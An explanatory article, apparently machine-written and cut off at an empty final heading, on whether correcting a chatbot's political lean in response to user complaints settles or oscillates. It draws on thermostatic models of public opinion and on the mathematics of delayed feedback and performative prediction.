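# Does correcting an AI model's political lean from user complaints converge or oscillate?

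## What is complaint-driven correction of a model's political lean?

Complaint-driven correction means changing how an AI model handles politics in response to complaints about its answers, releasing the changed model, and then listening for more complaints. Companies that make chatbots do this, and governments that run chatbots face the same pressure. The complaints come from ordinary users, elected officials, campaigners and occasionally the company's owner. Some people think the model favours the left and others think it favours the right, and both may well be complaining about the same answer.

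A long series of corrections is harder to reason about than a single one, because each change to the model also changes who is unhappy with it. If a developer moves a chatbot to the right to satisfy conservatives, they may complain less while progressives start complaining. The process might settle, possibly in the wrong place, or it might swing back and forth for years. Political scientists study a similar problem, the "thermostatic" response of voters to government policy.

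Political lean here means the average direction in which a model's answers favour one political side, with negative numbers for the left and positive numbers for the right. Developers can't observe the lean directly, so they rely on a measured slant, which is the number a particular test or survey gives and can differ from the actual lean. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used AI graders to score eight chatbots in role-played political dilemmas. It found that seven leaned left, but the graders also placed a deliberately balanced answer somewhat to the left of zero.

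### Where a model's political answers come from

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. In a chatbot, the continuation is an answer to the user's question. The political content of those answers mostly results from several stages of development rather than from anyone writing it by hand, and developers can redo some stages much faster than others.

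The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples, including political material and much other text from the internet. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled the training text of three openly documented models and used AI classifiers to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About one document in twenty in the four pretraining collections leaned left or right, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The researchers then compared the positions in the text with those the models took on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare,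 and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This association is strong but rests on only eight issues, and the researchers warn that it does not show that changing the text would shift the model in proportion.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In some of this training, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In other parts, people compare or rate answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. People cannot rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers commonly train a second program, a reward model, to predict the raters' preferences and score the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, collects several responses, rates them using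 a mixture of reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The weight on each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

A reward model with a political preference can therefore pass that preference on to a chatbot. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) demonstrates this with a modified reward model. At the extreme setting, the reward model picked whichever candidate answer to a political question scored highest for conservative over liberal argument, or the reverse. The researchers then trained a language model to reproduce the picks. The training data contained only questions and chosen answers, so the political preference entered only through which answers were chosen.

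In commercial practice the preference can enter without anyone intending it. Shibani Santurkar, who led an early study of whose opinions language models match, named hired raters and the companies as possible sources in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023). Her team found that models trained only on internet text tended towards the views of conservative, lower-income and less educated Americans, while models refined with human feedback tended towards those of liberal, richer and more educated ones. Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found the same left-leaning direction before and after fine-tuning in the one model family whose every stage they could inspect. Both teams may be right, because they tested different models with different questions. Santurkar's team used American opinion polls, and Ceron's used statements from European voting guides. In Ceron's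 study, the fine-tuning text was also more lopsided than the earlier training text, with four to six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Fine-tuning therefore seems able to strengthen or change a lean, and the strength of the lean beforehand seems to vary between models.

The last layer is the system prompt, written instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Khetan and Khetan record that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has included a line letting the model disregard a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Developers use the layers together. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewards its model Claude in training for treating different viewpoints with equal depth, then repeats the point in system prompts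 on its own website. Developers can also add filters that block certain questions or answers.

A developer can rewrite a model's instructions within hours and restore an earlier version in about a day. OpenAI did both in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed whatever they seemed to want. A developer can use the same methods to correct a political lean. By OpenAI's account, the release finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and staff changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Releasing a newly fine-tuned version takes longer. OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks. A new pretraining run takes months, even after the developer has gathered and cleaned the text.

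The fast tools don't change the underlying model, so a business that builds its own product on the same model, with its own system prompt, may get the old lean back.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a chatbot has a political lean of −8 on a scale where its developer wants 0. People ask it about taxes, abortion and the border. Most of them have no complaint or don't bother to make one. A few object, and their combined objections form the complaint signal, a rough indication of which way the model is off and by how much. Staff use this signal to choose a correction, then apply it through the system prompt or fine-tuning. They release the new version with a lean of, say, −3. Some users stop objecting, others who were content start, and the next round begins.

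The 0 in this example is the target, the lean that the corrections are meant to reach. Real targets are stated in words. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by the White House budget director, Vought, relays a presidential order that models bought by the US government be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Neither statement includes a number for engineers to aim for.

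A single left–right score also misses some faults. OpenAI looks for five separate faults in an answer: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing a political question without good reason. A chatbot that lectures left-wing and right-wing users equally could average zero. The left–right scale is still the right tool for judging whether a series of corrections settles, but a model can also change in ways the scale doesn't measure, such as by declining to answer.

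The analysis below relies mainly on two properties of the correction, its gain and its delay. Gain is the share of the reported error that the correction removes. A move from −8 to −3 has a gain of five-eighths, if the complaints reported the error accurately. With a gain above 1, the correction overshoots and the model ends up leaning the other way. Delay is the number of rounds between a model's behaviour and the correction that responds to it. Delays arise easily. Suppose a developer starts a ten-week retraining in response to January's complaints and edits the system prompt in the meantime to reduce them. When the retrained model arrives in the spring, it corrects for complaints about a version that nobody uses any more.

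### What counts as a complaint

The simplest complaint is a thumbs-down. It takes one click and doesn't show whether the objection was political, let alone in which direction. It can still change the model without anyone reviewing it. For example, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in its sycophantic GPT‑4o update, and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

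A written report takes more effort and lets the user explain the problem. US federal agencies must now ask their AI suppliers for a channel through which users can report answers that breach the neutrality rules, although Vought accepts a general inbox. These reports can lead to a supplier losing its contract, because agencies are to write the rules into contracts and include the right to terminate for default if a supplier refuses to correct an identified breach. Developers also ask for opinions directly. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, according to its *Intellectual freedom by design*.

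A viral screenshot shows one answer to a very large audience, and the person who posts it need not be complaining. On September 29, 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov website. When users asked about fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome, which contradicts President Trump. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, posted a screenshot of a similar answer, evidently pleased. A day later the chatbot answered the same question by saying that it does not comment on past elections, as The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

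It is less certain what caused the change. Weissert (2026) attributed it to the White House in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, while The Straits Times said it was unclear whether the administration had altered any settings. Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users were still getting answers when others got refusals. If the screenshot did prompt the change, praise from one party worked as a complaint to the other. The chatbot stopped answering the question about the 2020 election but continued to contradict the president about inflation, so it did not simply move left or right.

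An official's letter carries legal force, even though the evidence behind it is sometimes slender. Andrew Bailey, as attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after three chatbots ranked Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* sets out his demands under a state consumer-protection law, including one for internal records on how the companies select and censor inputs. A user who sent the same objection through a feedback form would have added one complaint to a queue. Regulators can also invite many complaints at once, as the Federal Trade Commission did in July 2026 when it requested public comment on a proposed policy, covered in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

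An owner's post differs from other complaints because the owner can order the change, so no developer counts it as just one complaint. Musk's public objections to Grok's answers in 2025 are the obvious example.

### Four ways the process can go

In this example, the target is zero, and each figure is the lean after one round of correction. The figures are invented, and the pattern is the same whichever side the model starts on.

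- Steady convergence: −8, −4, −2, −1, −0.5. Each correction removes half of the remaining error.
- Shrinking swings: +8, −4, +2, −1, +0.5. Each correction overshoots, but by less than the time before.
- Lasting or growing swings: −8, +8, −8, +8, or in the worse case −8, +12, −18, +27.
- Convergence to the wrong value: +8, +6, +5, +4.5, +4.25, and so on towards +4.

A developer would notice swings in the model's lean, because angry messages would arrive from one side and then the other, and journalists would write about the reversals. It is much harder to tell whether the lean is converging to the right value or the wrong one, because in both cases the corrections get smaller and the complaints die down.

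Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at +8 the developer receives 300 complaints that the model is too far right and 20 that it is too far left. It moves the model left. At +4 it receives 100 of each. The total has fallen by more than a third and the two sides are equal, so the developer thinks it has succeeded and stops. But the target is 0. If people who dislike a left-leaning model are quicker to complain, the developer might receive 20 complaints of "too far right" and 300 of "too far left" there. A developer that reached the target by luck would then respond to those complaints by moving the model away from it. The lean at which the two kinds of complaint are equal is the balance point, and it need not be the target.

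User indifference can produce the same result. Models usually have a tolerance band, a range of lean within which too few people object to trigger a correction. If hardly anyone complains about a model between −3 and +3, corrections that start from the left will tend to stop near −3, and those that start from the right will tend to stop near +3. Two developers with the same target and the same users could end up with models six points apart, even though both receive few complaints.

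User satisfaction is weak evidence that a model is sound. Before OpenAI released a sycophantic update in 2025, a small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. The sycophancy was obvious enough to come out within days. A model that sits four points to one side of its political target, and draws about as many complaints from each side, might go uncorrected for a long time.

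## How does public opinion respond when policy changes?

Voters and governments go through something much like complaint-driven correction, and political scientists have decades of yearly data on it. Suppose most people want more spending on defence and the government provides it. Some of them are now satisfied, and a few others start to think the military gets too much. Demand for more spending falls, even though nobody has changed their mind about how large the military should be. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995) compares the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is cold and stops once it is warm. In this pattern, now called thermostatic feedback, the public asks for less of something once it gets more of it, and vice versa.

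### Wlezien's model and its first tests

The model has three quantities. P is the actual level of policy, such as the size of the defence budget. P∗ is the level the public prefers, which Wlezien takes to be the preference of the median person, with equal numbers of people on either side. R is the public's relative preference, its wish for more or less than now exists:

R = P∗ − P

The same rule holds for changes from one year to the next, with Δ standing for "change in":

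ΔR = ΔP∗ − ΔP

Suppose P∗ is 100 and P is 90, so R is 10. If the government raises spending to 96, R falls to 4. But if a foreign crisis raises P∗ to 106 in the same year, R stays at 10, and the public will seem to have ignored the increase. A test for thermostatic feedback therefore has to account for changes in P∗.

P∗ is hard to measure because surveys hardly ever ask about it. Few people have a figure for the defence budget in mind, and Wlezien thought it absurd to suppose that they do. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, asks whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. Wlezien measured R as net support, the percentage who said "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". As stand-ins for P∗, he used dislike of the Soviet Union for defence and people's expectations about the economy for social spending.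 He then estimated how net support moved between 1977 and 1991 when Congress changed its inflation-adjusted appropriations, the money it authorises.

Each 1% rise in defence appropriations lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.70 percentage points, and cuts raised it at the same rate. Fifteen years is a small sample, but the estimate fell only slightly, to 2.46, when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years with the largest increases.

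For social spending, Wlezien pooled five programmes (big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare) over the same 15 years, giving 75 observations. People hardly reacted to the budget of the programme they were asked about. Net support fell by an estimated 0.03 points for each 1% rise, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and only welfare showed a reliable response of its own. But when he used the total budget for all five programmes instead, net support fell by 0.18 points for each 1% rise, and this estimate was reliable. People apparently knew that the government had cut or expanded "social programmes" without knowing which ones.

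Wlezien attributed this to visibility, arguing that people could easily learn about the defence budget from the news but had much less information about individual social programmes. Some details of his results support this. People at all levels of education responded similarly to defence spending, while better-educated people responded more strongly than others to social spending. People also responded to appropriations, which are decisions that journalists report, and showed no separate response to the spending that followed. But Wlezien did not measure news coverage. His model also worked poorly for crime, foreign aid and space, which he thought people cared less about, so it is hard to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of how much people care.

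The public responded 15 times as strongly to defence spending as to total social spending. A policy change can therefore greatly reduce demand for more in one area and hardly affect it in another.

Wlezien's figures also imply that the public's preferred level of defence spending kept rising. If Congress had frozen the defence budget in real terms, and attitudes to the Soviet Union had stayed the same, net support for more spending would have grown by about 11.5 points a year. Keeping net support steady required a real increase of about 4.3% a year. A government could therefore face growing complaints about a policy it had not changed.

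### How demand and policy can reach equilibrium

In the thermostatic model in Soroka and Wlezien's book *Degrees of Democracy*, policymakers change policy in response to public demand for change, and that demand weakens as policy gets closer to what the public prefers. The book covers 19 policy areas across the United States, Britain and Canada. It reports evidence for both responses, though their strength varies between areas and countries.

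Soroka and Wlezien's 2004 working paper, also titled *Degrees of Democracy*, gives the equation for the second half. Leaving out the constant and the random error, it is

ΔP(t) = b × R(t−1) + other influences

where t is the year and b measures how strongly policymakers respond. The other influences include which party governs. Policy responds to the previous year's R because governments make most budget decisions in the year before the money is due.

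Now suppose P∗ stays fixed and there are no other influences. Policymakers close a share b of the gap each year, so the gap that remains is

R(t) = (1 − b) × R(t−1)

Here b is the gain of the correction, so if b is one half, the gap halves every year. Demand for change fades as policy approaches P∗, and the system reaches equilibrium when R is zero. Policymakers can make this correction without knowing P∗, as long as they know whether people want more or less and roughly how strongly. If b is above 1, policy overshoots P∗ and the public starts asking for the opposite.

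*Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News* (Wlezien and Soroka, 2024) tested both parts of the model on American defence, welfare and health spending from 1980 to 2018. The General Social Survey takes place in March and Congress usually settles the budget in the autumn, which helped separate the two effects. Stronger demand for spending in the spring went with larger budget increases later that year, and larger increases went with weaker demand the following spring. This fits the model, but policymakers followed the public only loosely. Public demand, news coverage and the previous year's budget change together accounted for about a sixth of the variation in budget changes.

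That may be why American opinion has not settled. Wlezien saw it drift in a conservative direction through the 1970s and in a liberal direction through the 1980s. He reasoned that if policymakers had responded only to the public's preferences, demand would have reached equilibrium quickly. In a Niskanen Center interview, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), he said that politicians sometimes overshoot by mistake, but that parties also have aims of their own. When Democrats take office, they push policy to the left of the average voter, and they go further the longer they stay. On this account, much of the swing comes from the people who control policy, and the public's feedback restrains them but not enough to stop it.

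### What people are reacting to

The thermostat seems to need a well-informed public, but most research on political knowledge suggests that the public isn't well informed. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues propose a version that requires less knowledge, which they call the implied thermostat. Nearly everyone knows who the president is, and the public as a whole knows that Democrats generally favour more government and Republicans less. People can use this to infer which way policy is moving without following it.

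Their example is Barack Obama's Affordable Care Act. Its central feature, the requirement to have health insurance, came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the plan resembled one the Republican Mitt Romney put forward in Massachusetts. The public still saw it as decisively liberal. The researchers say this was because a Democratic president championed it and Democrats provided almost all the votes.

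*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier manuscript by the same four researchers (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues), shows how this could produce cycles even if every voter's preferred policy stayed fixed. For example, Democratic policy might sit at 30 and Republican policy at 70 on a left-to-right scale, with a third of voters to the left of 30, a third in between and a third to the right of 70. Under a Democratic government, only the left-hand group, 33% of voters, says that government should do more. Under a Republican government, the middle group says so too, which raises the figure to 67%. When Democrats next win, the middle group changes its answer back and the figure returns to 33%.

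The researchers looked for this pattern in 21 long series of opinion data on issues that regularly divide the parties. In 20 of them, opinion moved on average away from the president's party, although only about half of these movements were statistically significant. The count overstates the evidence somewhat, because several of the series cover overlapping subjects, such as the size and scope of government. In ten other series, on issues where the parties seldom offer clear alternatives, including space and Social Security, opinion did not move reliably against the president's party. Support for equal rights for black, female and gay Americans grew over the long run whichever party held power.

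An apparent response to policy might instead be a response to the party in power. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, tested this using American data on four areas of social spending from 1976 to 2019. When they accounted for the president's party, the estimated response to spending fell by only about one seventh. Party also had a separate effect, so people seem to respond to both.

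In that study, Van Hauwaert and colleagues mainly sought to explain why demand for spending in different areas tends to rise and fall together, and they found two reasons. Economic growth raises demand for spending in several areas at once, and people react to total social spending more than to the budget for the area they are asked about. As a result, a large increase in health spending can reduce demand for environmental spending. However, nearly half of the movement in demand was specific to one area, and demand for education spending showed no reliable response to either total social spending or the education budget.

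Most people can only learn about total spending from the news. *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness* (Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien, 2019) used a computer program to search about 600,000 stories on defence, published in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1980 and 2015, and count the sentences suggesting that spending was going up or down. The balance matched the direction of the actual budget in 29 of 36 years. In surveys from part of this period, coverage affected how people who followed the news closely thought spending was changing, but it had no detectable effect on those who hardly followed the news.

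The part of the coverage that did not match actual spending had the opposite effect on opinion. When the news reported more increases than the budget justified, people wanted more defence spending. The researchers suggest that such coverage reflects factors such as threats to national security, which raise P∗. News can therefore strengthen the thermostat when people learn from it what the government has done, or work against it when it changes what they want.

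Public opinion may respond less to policy changes where people can't get reliable news. In *Freedom of the Press and Public Responsiveness*, Hiaeshutter-Rice, Soroka and Wlezien compared 24 countries and found signs that people respond less to social spending where governments restrict the press. The evidence is modest, since the result for welfare narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance and depended a good deal on including Mexico.

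### Where feedback is weak or runs the other way

James Stimson, one of the researchers behind the implied thermostat, had earlier argued that the public accepts a range of policies and pushes back only when government moves outside it. He called this range the "zone of acquiescence", a term Neuner and colleagues cite. It is the political equivalent of a tolerance band. In Wlezien's surveys, between a quarter and a half of respondents said that spending was about right, depending on the subject and the year, so many people accepted the existing level.

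Wlezien's model has no such zone. He assumed that the people who say "about right" range from those who almost want more to those who almost want less. Each increase in spending then leads a few more of them to say they want less, so R changes gradually. Corrections could then continue all the way to P∗. If Stimson is right, corrections stop at the edge of the zone, and policymakers can't use the public's signal to choose a point inside it.

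Other political scientists, many of them following Paul Pierson, expect policy to reinforce itself. A new programme creates beneficiaries who want to keep it, and eventually everyone else regards it as normal. Coggins and colleagues mention that Republicans once opposed Social Security, the American public pension, but stopped after it became immensely popular. In Wlezien's terms, this positive feedback pulls P∗ towards P. People come to want the policy they already have, so R shrinks without any correction to the policy.

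Positive and thermostatic feedback could both operate, at different speeds. When Hiaeshutter-Rice and colleagues accounted for several influences together, people wanted less additional welfare spending in countries where current spending was higher, but more where average spending between 1990 and 2006 had been higher. Perhaps people react against recent increases while growing attached to old ones. Or people in some countries may always have liked welfare spending more, and their governments may have spent more for that reason. The researchers used past spending as a rough measure of these long-standing differences, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

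The model also treats the public as a single body, although rich and poor people want different things. This matters less than it might seem, because research reviewed by Van Hauwaert and colleagues shows that when high earners become more conservative, people on middle and low incomes typically do too, even from different starting positions. The groups can still react by different amounts when a policy favours one of them. Stuart Soroka said in the Niskanen Center interview that after George W. Bush cut taxes in the early 2000s, the belief that taxes were too high fell most among the people who had gained most from the cuts, chiefly the rich and to a lesser extent the middle class.

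### How far do chatbot users behave like voters?

A complaint about a chatbot's politics usually expresses a relative preference. A user who calls the model too left-wing wants it further right than it is now, but rarely says how far. If P is the model's lean and P∗ is the lean that users prefer on average, Wlezien's first equation applies directly. When the developer moves the model right, some users who called it too left-wing should stop complaining, and some users on the left should start. If the developer kept switching the model between two fixed positions, complaints would cycle just as preferences do in the imaginary electorate with parties at 30 and 70, even if no user's politics changed.

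Americans are much keener on "spending on the poor" than on "welfare", but Soroka pointed out that answers to survey questions about the two rise and fall almost in step. He concluded that such questions are good at showing changes in demand and bad at showing what level people want. The same is probably true of complaint buttons and feedback forms. If complaints that the model is too right-wing double after an update, the developer learns something about the update but much less about where the lean should be, because a different form or request for feedback might have produced a different balance of complaints from the start.

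The General Social Survey has a clear advantage over user complaints because it samples the whole public, including people who think spending is about right. Users choose whether to complain, so R as the developer sees it may differ from R among all users.

A more serious problem for the analogy is that users cannot observe a chatbot's average lean, whereas the United States has one defence budget and newspapers print the figure. Users see only their own conversations and the screenshots that others share, and they may get different answers to the same question, as happened with the America.gov chatbot.

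When a business builds a product on a developer's model, customers also can't easily tell which company produced the lean. Similarly, Soroka and Wlezien expected the public to respond less when national and local governments share a policy, because people find it harder to see what each government is doing.

This suggests that users would respond weakly to a moderate change in a chatbot's average lean, more as the public responds to spending on a single social programme than to defence spending. A single notorious answer could provoke a very strong response even if the average didn't change. These are inferences from public spending, and the actual responses might be quite different in size. But if users mostly fail to notice corrections, slow feedback isn't the developer's only problem. Soroka and Wlezien argue in *The Thermostatic Model* (2009) that when the public doesn't notice what policymakers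 do, its preferences contain little meaningful information and policymakers have little incentive to act on them.

Users who don't know how a model leans may judge it as voters judge policy, by looking at who is in charge. Someone who knows Elon Musk's politics might assume that Grok is right-wing without having used it, and someone who thinks of technology companies as progressive might assume that a rival chatbot is left-wing. Correcting the model would do little to satisfy either of them. A company could also receive many complaints after its owner endorsed a candidate, even if the model had not changed. Voters use party labels alongside real information about policy, so chatbot users probably wouldn't rely entirely on the owner's reputation. Still, a developer would be wrong to treat every complaint as evidence of the model's lean.

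Users may also form a general opinion of a chatbot's politics, as voters do about social spending. If so, complaints about its answers on abortion could fall after the developer changed only its answers on tax. The developer might then attribute the drop to the wrong correction, or decide that the abortion answers no longer needed work.

The public is slow to catch up with policy changes, even though governments set budgets only once a year. Wlezien said in the interview that people respond to signals about policy that have built up over several years, and that he had expected them to react more to the latest change. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in hours. If users' impressions of a chatbot also build up slowly, many will go on complaining about a lean that the developer has already corrected. A developer that assumes those complaints are about the current version will correct the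 same lean again.

The second half of the model, in which policymakers respond to R, fits developers less well. Politicians have a reason to follow the public because voters can remove them, but developers don't face elections. A developer can lose subscribers or a federal contract, but this gives paying customers and officials far more influence than ordinary users have. Users can also switch to another chatbot, and the developer may mistake the end of their complaints for success.

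American policy swings partly because parties with different aims take turns in office. An AI developer has the advantage of not facing elections, so it avoids this cause of swings as long as it keeps a steady target rather than taking its target from whichever party is in power.

A company also probably doesn't respond to complaints at a steady rate. In Soroka and Wlezien's equation, b is a constant, so a gap twice as large produces a correction twice as large. Legislatures come closer to this than companies might, because they have to pass a budget every year whether or not anyone is angry. A developer has no such schedule. It could ignore moderate complaints for months and then make a drastic change during one bad week. Its b would then be close to zero for most of the year and well above 1 for a few days.

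## When do repeated corrections settle, and when do they swing?

Whether repeated corrections settle depends mostly on how much of the error each one removes and how old the complaints behind it are. For instance, even a developer that removes only a fifth of the reported error each week can produce swings that keep growing if the complaints are ten weeks out of date.

### When complaints describe the current version

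Let e be the error, meaning the model's lean minus the target, so that a model ten points too far left has an error of −10. If the complaints describe the current version accurately, the error follows the same rule as the gap between policy and public preference in Soroka and Wlezien's model, with k now standing for the gain:

next e = (1 − k) × e

With a gain of 1.5, each round multiplies the error by −0.5, so the model overshoots the target every time but ends up closer to it. With a gain of exactly 2, it alternates between two positions indefinitely, and above 2 each swing is larger than the last. The first section's invented figures for steady convergence, shrinking swings and growing swings use gains of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, respectively.

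This leaves a lot of room for mistakes. A developer that means to halve the error with each correction, but corrects three times as much as it intended, will still reach the target after some swings to either side.

The developer doesn't fully control the gain, however. It depends on how many complaints each point of error produces and on how far the developer moves the model for each complaint. Suppose a point of error produces 30 complaints and the developer moves the model one point for every 50. The gain is 0.6. If the number of users then quadruples and the procedure stays the same, a point of error produces 120 complaints, the gain rises to 2.4, and the swings start to grow. A more prominent feedback button could also raise the gain. Counting complaints per thousand conversations would correct for the growth in users but not for the button.

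In practice, the swings can't grow forever, because a model can only become so partisan and someone would presumably step in. But if the gain is above 2, the procedure will never settle by itself.

### When complaints describe an older version

Now suppose that each correction responds to the error from d rounds ago:

next e = e − k × (e from d rounds ago)

With a gain of 0.8 and no delay, a model with a lean of −10 moves to −2 and then −0.4. With a delay of one round, a model that has already spent two rounds at −10 moves to −2, +6, +7.6, +2.8 and then −3.3.

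The first correction moves the model to −2, as intended. But the complaints reaching the developer are still about the version at −10, so the developer moves the model another eight points to the right, to +6. The next complaints are about the version at −2, so the developer moves the model further right again, to +7.6. The swings then shrink, with later peaks of −5.5 and +3.8, but the developer needs 20 corrections before the model stays within one point of the target. With a gain of 0.25, the lean would go to −7.5, −5, −3.1, −1.9, −1.1 and −0.6, coming within one point in six corrections without crossing the target.

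For a one-round delay, a little algebra shows where the limits are. Look for solutions in which every round multiplies the error by the same number, r. Putting that into the equation gives r² − r + k = 0, so

r = (1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2

If k is at most 0.25, r is a real number between 0 and 1 and the error shrinks steadily. If k is above 0.25, the formula takes the square root of a negative number, so r is complex and the error swings back and forth. The size of the swing is multiplied by √k each round, so it dies out only if k is below 1.

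*PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives the limit for any delay d. The paper is about training neural networks faster by splitting the work between processors, which means that some updates rely on out-of-date versions of the network. Its simplest model has the same equation as above, with random noise added, and stays stable if k is below 2 × sin(π / (4d + 2)).

A stricter limit applies if the developer wants to avoid crossing the target at all. If the model starts from a steady lean, k must be no more than d^d / (d+1)^(d+1). Braverman and Johnson (2019) restate this older result in *On oscillation of difference equations with continuous time and variable delays*.

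| Delay, in rounds | Swings die out if the gain is below | The lean never crosses the target if the gain is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

A single round of delay therefore halves the first limit and cuts the second to a quarter of its value. For long delays, both limits are roughly inversely proportional to the delay. When Yang and colleagues simulated a gain of 0.2 with a delay of ten steps, the error grew rapidly, as the formula predicts, because the first limit at that delay is about 0.15. They also tested the formula on a small statistical model with 12 adjustable numbers, and training broke down along the line the formula predicted.

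The delay is measured in correction rounds, not weeks, so correcting more often can make the swings worse. Suppose complaints always lag ten weeks behind the model, perhaps because users are slow to revise their impressions of it. A developer that edits the system prompt every week faces a ten-round delay, and a gain of 0.2 produces growing swings. With one correction every ten weeks, the same complaints would be one round old, and the same gain would bring the model to the target without overshooting.

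*A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) shows that updating a model at every step on delayed information trains it no faster than making one update and waiting for its result before making the next. In the example with a gain of 0.8, a developer that skipped every second correction would go from −10 to −2, stay there for a round, and then reach −0.4, while a developer that corrected every time would be at +7.6 by then.

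Complaints usually vary in age. Braverman and Johnson also give a rule for this case, which divides each part of the gain by the no-crossing limit for its own delay. If the results add up to more than 1, the lean will keep crossing the target. For example, a developer might respond with a gain of 0.1 to complaints that are one round old and another 0.1 to complaints that are two rounds old. The sum is 0.1/0.25 + 0.1/0.148, or about 1.08, so the lean will overshoot even with these cautious gains.

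A developer can also create a delay by keeping old complaints in its training data. Suppose it retrains on equal numbers of complaints about the current version and the previous one, with a gain of 1. After two rounds at −10, the model moves to 0, the developer's target. But half of the complaints in the next round's data are about the version at −10, and they push the model to +5. It then goes to +2.5, −1.3 and −1.9. If the developer had discarded the old complaints, the model would have stayed at 0.

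More examples usually make training more reliable, so instead of throwing data away, the developer could record which version each complaint was about. If a user wanted a version at −10 to move ten points to the right, the target is 0, even if the model has since moved. Applying the same ten-point shift to the current version would miss that target. This approach requires decent estimates of each version's lean and of how much change the user wanted, but complaints seldom say how much.

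### Retraining on data that the model has influenced

So far the developer has worked from a single number. In practice it may use complaints, ratings or conversations in training and let the training determine the size of the correction. Machine-learning researchers study this kind of loop as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it up. Complaint-driven correction is more like the traffic example, because moving a model to the right produces requests to move it to the left.

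Such a loop has a resting point if users ask a very left-wing model to move right and a very right-wing model to move left, and their requests change without sudden jumps in between. At some lean the requests must then cancel, and this is the balance point from the first section. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace a similar argument to three economists of the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. The economists showed that a published forecast can still come true, even though people react to it, so long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Simon was thinking of election forecasts that sway voters.

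Reaching that point is harder. In the procedure that Perdomo and colleagues analyse, the developer releases a model, collects the data that people produce in response, fits the best model it can to those data, and releases that one. They call a model stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. They proved that the procedure converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1

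Sensitivity is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The other two quantities describe the loss, which measures how badly a model fits its data. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and smoothness limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by no more than the left-hand side of the formula.

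The condition is simpler if the model learns the average of its data, using squared error as the loss. Smoothness and curvature are then equal, so the data must shift by less than one point for every point the model moves. If people react more strongly than that, retraining can fail to settle.

Retraining can also fail to settle when a small change in the prediction makes the outcome jump. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, even though a constant prediction of one half would do better. A chatbot's lean could oscillate in the same way if its developer looked only at which side was complaining more and always moved the model by four points. Starting from −10, the lean would go to −6, −2, +2, −2, +2 and so on.

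A model can be stable without being good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because a developer finds no reason to change a stable model in the data it generates, even if another model would have done better once released. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model is close to the best one when people react only weakly to the model, where "best" means having the lowest loss on the data the model itself produces. If those data consist of complaints from an unrepresentative set of users, a developer could end up with a stable, low-loss model that misses the intended political target.

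### What happens when the model's influence is strong

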